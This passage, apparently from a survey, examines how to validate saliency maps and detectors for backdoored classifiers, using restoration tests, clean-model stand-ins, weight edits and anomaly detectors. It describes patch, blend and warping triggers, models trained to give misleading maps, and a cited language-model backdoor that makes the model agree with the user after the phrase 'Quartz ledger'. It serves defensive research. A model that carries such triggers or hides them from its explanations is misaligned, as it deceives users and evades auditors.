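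Restoring a pixel outside the trigger has no effect, because the two images are identical there. The outcome depends only on which trigger pixels are among the top $k$%. Once all of them are restored, the image is the original photograph. Ya and colleagues criticize tests that blank out or blur the important regions because the altered images differ from anything in the training data. This test avoids much of that problem, though some of it remains at intermediate values of $k$, where the image contains a patch with holes in it. The test also doesn't change the network, so it meets Yang and colleagues' requirement that a benchmark mustn't change the function being explained.

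BackX measures trigger recall, the attack success rate after restoration, and the fractional logit change. The attack success rate should fall quickly as $k$ grows. The fractional logit change tracks the class score before the softmax, so it can detect changes too small to alter a prediction. For example, if restoring some pixels lowers the target class's score from 12 to 9 and the runner-up has 5, the attack still succeeds even though the score has fallen by a quarter.

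Trigger recall and the attack success rate can lead to different conclusions, so both are worth reporting. A backdoor may stop working when it loses a few important pixels, so removing the pixels a map highlights could disable it even if the map's recall is only 0.20. Another backdoor may still work after losing most of the patch, as Lin and colleagues saw on an AlexNet.

Yang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare nine attribution methods over a range of $k$. They argue that such comparisons are unreliable unless all the methods explain the same output and their scores are processed in the same way. A ranking at one value of $k$ also may not hold at others, because one method may find a few crucial pixels first while another may eventually recover more of the patch.

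### When part of the trigger is enough

A backdoor that keeps working after restoration is harder to interpret than one that stops. Méloux and colleagues analyse a tiny system with the same difficulty. An input $X$, either 0 or 1, goes to two units, $A$ and $B$, which both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. Explanations that mention only $A$, only $B$, or both all reproduce the output equally well. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because the first two are equally short.

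Suppose that either half of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. A map marks the left half, and restoring that half leaves the attack success rate at 95% because the right half still activates the backdoor. This doesn't show that the left half is irrelevant. Occlusion would understate the importance of each half for the same reason wherever its window touched only one.

Méloux and colleagues resolve their example by setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which reveals that this unit is sufficient by itself. The equivalent for a trigger is to paste only the marked trigger pixels onto the original photograph and see whether the backdoor fires. BackX's restoration tests whether the backdoor needs the marked pixels, and pasting tests whether they are enough:

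| After restoring the marked pixels | After pasting only the marked pixels | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor stops | Backdoor fires | The marked pixels are necessary and sufficient |
| Backdoor stops | Backdoor doesn't fire | The backdoor also needs trigger pixels that the map left out |
| Backdoor still fires | Backdoor fires | The marked pixels are enough, but so are the remaining ones |
| Backdoor still fires | Backdoor doesn't fire | The marked pixels do little by themselves |

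Even the last result doesn't prove that the marked pixels are irrelevant. Suppose a trigger has three strips and any two of them activate the backdoor. A map that marks only one strip would give this result, even though the backdoor needs that strip when another is missing. Testing the marked pixels together with other parts of the patch would show whether they matter in this way, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

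Each test needs its own baseline. Suppose a map recovers 200 of the 400 trigger pixels, and restoring them lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 8%. If restoring 200 randomly chosen trigger pixels lowers the rate to 10%, the backdoor is fragile, and the result is no evidence that the map identifies the more important trigger pixels. If the random choice lowers the rate only to 80%, the map has found a part of the trigger that matters more than the rest. The random pixels should also form a region similar in shape to the one the map recovered, because restoring 200 scattered pixels damages a pattern differently from restoring one contiguous half.

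BackX runs neither a clean nor a randomized model, and its tests can't replace those controls. A program that ignored the network and marked every conspicuous square would score well on BackX's tests, as it would on Lin and colleagues' recovering rate. A method with the invented recalls of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.62 would also score well if removing 280 pixels were enough to disable the backdoor. Such a method may be useful for removing a patch, but its highlight would look much the same on a clean model.

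## When no matching clean model or trigger mask exists

The comparisons so far suit researchers who plant the backdoor themselves, since they know the trigger and can train a matching clean model. An auditor usually has only the suspect model and perhaps a few photographs on which it behaves oddly. The auditor then has to use some other network in place of the clean model, and every candidate differs from the suspect in more than the backdoor.

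### Stand-ins for the clean model

The checkpoint from before fine-tuning is often the easiest to get, because many classifiers start from a public pretrained network. But fine-tuning may have taught the model its task and its backdoor together. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one round of fine-tuning trains a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, and to agree with the user whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger". The earlier checkpoint presumably does neither, so comparing the two models can't isolate the backdoor.

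For image classifiers, the earlier checkpoint may not have an output for the target class. A network pretrained on ImageNet, for example, has no class for speed-limit signs, so it can't produce a saliency map for that class. Training a new output layer on clean signs would fix this, but it requires clean data.

If clean data is available, one can make a control by fine-tuning the same checkpoint in the same way without the poison. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues used such controls to study six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On three standard tests, the backdoored versions were about as accurate as the controls. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. They conclude that this sort of poisoning affects more than the model's response to the trigger. They made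 no saliency maps, but the backdoored model's maps could differ from the control's for the same reason, so this control still needs maps of photographs without the trigger.

An auditor may be unable to train a matching clean model. Hughes and colleagues assume that a defender has no access to the training data, because the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples or another organization may have trained the model. Auditors can train a clean model on data they collect themselves, but it will then differ from the suspect model in its ordinary training images as well as in the backdoor.

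A few independently trained public models can give some idea of how much saliency maps vary among ordinary networks. But these models may differ from the suspect in architecture, preprocessing and training data, any of which can change how strongly a map marks a patch. The p-value from ranking the suspect among clean models is valid only if all the models share a training recipe, so it doesn't apply here.

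Public models may also have the same backdoor. Abad and colleagues point out that large datasets such as ImageNet draw on untrusted sources and that human inspection can miss poisoned images. A poisoned public dataset may affect every model trained on it. All their maps would then highlight the trigger, and the auditor would mistake the backdoor for an ordinary reaction to the patch. If the auditor has the trigger, measuring the attack success rate on each public model would reveal the problem.

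### Taking the backdoor out of the suspect

The auditor can also try to turn the suspect model into a clean one. Fine-pruning removes some of the network's neurons and then briefly trains the rest on clean images. Abad and colleagues found that it weakened a patch backdoor without noticeably lowering clean accuracy, and that pruning 90% of the neurons almost eliminated the backdoor. But pruning and retraining alter much of the network, so its saliency maps could change for reasons other than the backdoor's removal.

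Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, make a much narrower change. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. An extra classification token gathers information from the others and determines the prediction. Every layer adds its output to the tokens' current values. To find how the trigger changes these values at layer $l$, Karayalçin and colleagues take $N$ images $x_i$, stamp the trigger on a copy $x'_i$ of each, and average the differences in activation:

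$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^l(x'_i) - h^l(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is the activation at layer $l$. Adding this vector to the activations of all tokens made the networks assign 93.7% of clean images to the target class, which is good evidence that the direction carries the backdoor. They then choose the direction $\hat r$ from one layer and remove it from the weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

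If $\hat r$ has length 1, then $\hat r^{\top}W_{\text{new}} = 0$, so the edited layer can't add anything along that direction. They apply the edit to the first embedding layer and to every matrix whose output goes into the tokens. The averages for the 33 networks with an initial attack success rate of at least 90% were:

| Dataset | Networks | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
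|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The exception was a trigger that blends a faint picture into the whole image. On one CIFAR-100 network with this trigger, the attack still succeeded 54% of the time.

Karayalçin and colleagues' results suggest a saliency control, although they don't draw saliency maps and no published study seems to have tried it. The control would compare saliency maps of a triggered image before and after the edit. If trigger recall fell from, say, 60% to 2%, the highlight would depend on the direction that the edit removed. Apart from that direction, the two networks would match more closely than any separately trained pair.

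However, the highlight could depend on that direction without depending on a backdoor. The direction is the network's average response to the patch, and a clean network can also respond to a yellow square. Removing that response from a clean network might erase a highlight too. The edited suspect therefore can't replace a clean model where one is needed, which is to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary reaction to the patch. Making the same edit to a known clean network, if one exists, would show how much recall falls without a backdoor.

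The edit can also damage the target class. In the published results for one CIFAR-100 network with a patch trigger, accuracy on clean target-class images seems to have fallen from 90% to zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%, because the target class is one of a hundred. A network that never predicts the target class automatically has an attack success rate of zero, and its map for that class is a poor control. Accuracy on the target class therefore needs a separate check.

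*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) addresses similar side effects in language models, using the same kind of weight edit on backdoors that make a model refuse requests. With the original training data, the trigger also produced the planted refusal to harmful requests, which the model should refuse anyway. Removing the backdoor could then look like damage to the model's safety training, so the researchers added harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with ordinary refusals, to the training data.

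All these edits require the trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) comes closest to the proposed saliency control, but it removes the trigger from the image and does not change the model. The Grad-CAM highlight then moves from the patch back to the traffic sign or the fish. This shows that the patch attracted the highlight, but not that a backdoor was responsible.

### Finding a mask, or doing without one

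An auditor who has the same photograph with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the trigger mask. If the auditor has only the triggered photograph, using the brightest region of the suspect model's saliency map as the mask makes trigger recall high by construction, even if the map is pure noise. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the region on some photographs and measuring recall on others.

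A better test is to cut out the highlighted region, paste it onto new photographs and measure how often the model predicts the suspected target class. If it nearly always does, the auditor has a working trigger and knows its mask. That trigger may not be the one the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues searched the vocabularies of their language models and found many strings besides the planted one that set off the unwanted behaviour.

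NeuronInspect, the 2019 detector by Huang and colleagues, needs neither a trigger nor a clean model. It uses the suspect's other classes as the reference. For each clean image, it computes a gradient map for every class, keeping only positive gradients. Huang and colleagues expected the target class's map to mark one small, compact region that stays the same from image to image. They combine three measurements for each class:

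$$F = \lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert \nabla^2 M\rVert_1 + \lambda_3\lVert T(M_1)\oplus\dots\oplus T(M_k)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the total score in the map $M$. The second is large if the scores change abruptly between neighbouring pixels. In the third, $T$ turns the maps of $k$ images into black and white, and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) is meant to count the pixels where they disagree. As written, this works only when $k$ is even, because three identical maps combine to give the same map instead of a blank one.

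A backdoor's target class should have an unusually low $F$. The anomaly index is the distance of $F$ from the median over all classes, divided by the median of those distances. A class counts as a target if its index is above 2. On MNIST, the index was 1.77 for a clean network and between 3.64 and 6.67 for four networks with triggers of 1×1 to 4×4 pixels. On German traffic signs, it was 1.34 for a clean network and between 3.04 and 4.03 for twenty combinations of trigger pattern, position and size. NeuronInspect identified the correct class every time. Neural Cleanse, which has to reconstruct the trigger, missed all four backdoors with 14×14 triggers and took about ten times as long.

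Comparing classes within one model helps because every map comes from the same photograph and network, so a method that marks every conspicuous object should do so for all classes. But an ordinary class may also have a small, consistent feature, such as a symbol that always appears in the middle of a sign. Huang and colleagues give the index of only one clean network per dataset, and 1.77 is close to the threshold, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The weights $\lambda$ also differed between the two datasets. On one traffic-sign network, the first two measurements missed the backdoor when used alone, and the third flagged two non-target classes along with the target.

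*Rethinking interpretation* (2023) looks for a trigger without triggered images by constructing maps for a whole class instead of a single photograph. On three backdoored VGG-16 networks, the maps of the target class contained a recognizable trace of the trigger. The demonstration was small, and the results were judged by eye.

### A detector trained on other networks

*TrojanInterpret* (Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues, DAMDID conference, 2023) describes a detector that uses clean models as a reference population. The detector is a classifier trained to tell clean from backdoored networks by the distribution of their saliency scores. The networks came from a 2022 competition, which provided training, validation and test sets of 1,000 networks each. Half were clean, a quarter had patch backdoors, and a quarter had "blend" backdoors, whose trigger is faint noise over the whole image.

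Pilipenko and colleagues first altered some images to make a network's outputs as strong or as weak as possible. They stamped random patches or noise on these and on ordinary images, since a detector wouldn't know the real trigger. They then computed gradient maps on every network without rescaling the scores, and made histograms of the scores, including separate ones for the highest. The classifier learned from the histograms. Its results, with AUROC in addition to accuracy, were:

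| Images | Blend: accuracy | Blend: AUROC | Patch: accuracy | Patch: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Traffic signs | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The detector hardly worked on patches. If the test kept the competition's ratio of two clean networks to each patch-backdoored one, a detector that always answered "clean" would be right 67% of the time. Pilipenko and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the patch's small area, which has little effect on statistics for the whole image. Their random patches may also have failed to activate the real backdoors.

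The results for blend triggers look much better, but the reported accuracy and AUROC are inconsistent. At the same ratio, an accuracy of 0.98 implies an AUROC of at least 0.94 if both come from the same scores on the same networks. The reported AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 0.80 and 0.86, so the two measures must come from different calculations or test sets. Even if the method were reliable, it would require hundreds of labelled networks similar to the suspect.

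More recent detectors rely on predictions or weights instead of saliency. *Model X-ray* (2024) maps the regions around clean images where a classifier predicts each class, and looks for a class that covers an abnormally large area. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares how often an object detector predicts each class with the frequency expected from its training data. Neither method needs a clean model, but they don't show which pixels caused a particular prediction.

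### Triggers that cover the whole image

Some triggers have no patch to highlight. Of the attacks that Abad and colleagues tested, WaNet warps the image slightly, and SSBA adds a faint noise pattern that differs for each image. Both change pixels throughout the image, so the trigger mask covers practically all of it. Trigger recall for any map's top $k$% of pixels is then $k$%, whether the model is backdoored, clean or randomized.

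Weighting each pixel by how much the trigger changed it doesn't solve the problem for warping. If the warp moves the picture by a small distance $u(p)$ at pixel $p$, the pixel's value changes by about

$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx u(p)\cdot\nabla x(p)$$

where $\nabla x$ is the rate at which brightness changes across the image. The change is nearly zero in a clear sky and large at the outline of a bird. A map of the changed pixels therefore looks like an edge map, and a saliency method that only traces edges would match it well on any network.

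Restoring pixels works better than measuring overlap. The BackX benchmark of Yang and colleagues takes the top $k$% of pixels in a saliency map and restores them from the clean original of the image. It requires only that original, so it covers blended and sample-specific triggers as well as visible ones. To add both controls to this test, one could also take the top $k$% of pixels from the clean and randomized models' maps, restore each set in a separate copy of the image, and give every copy to the backdoored model. If restoring the top 5% of pixels from the backdoored model's map stops the attack, but it takes 30% with the other maps, the first map contains information about the backdoor. Pixels chosen at random and by an edge detector would be useful baselines, especially for warping.

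One should first check that the backdoor works. When Abad and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training images, the attack success rate reached at most 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for a patch.

One can also compare activations instead of pixels. Karayalçin and colleagues found that the direction for warping and sample-specific noise triggers appears in the classification token at earlier layers than the direction for a fixed patch. They suggest that a network can detect a faint disturbance in each square of the image separately, whereas a patch requires it to detect particular features in particular places. They also built a detector that uses only the weights to check whether the early layers' output is unusually well aligned with the direction that favours one class. It easily detected WaNet, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed on patch triggers. Running it on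 clean models of the same architecture would show how often such alignment arises without a backdoor.

### Maps that mislead by design

*Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) shows that an attacker can train a model to produce misleading saliency maps. If an untrusted party trained the suspect model, a map that doesn't mark the trigger is weak evidence that the model ignores it. Clean and randomized models don't solve this problem, because they show how the saliency method behaves on other weights. The auditor has to test the suspect model's output directly, by covering or restoring the suspicious pixels and measuring how the class score changes.
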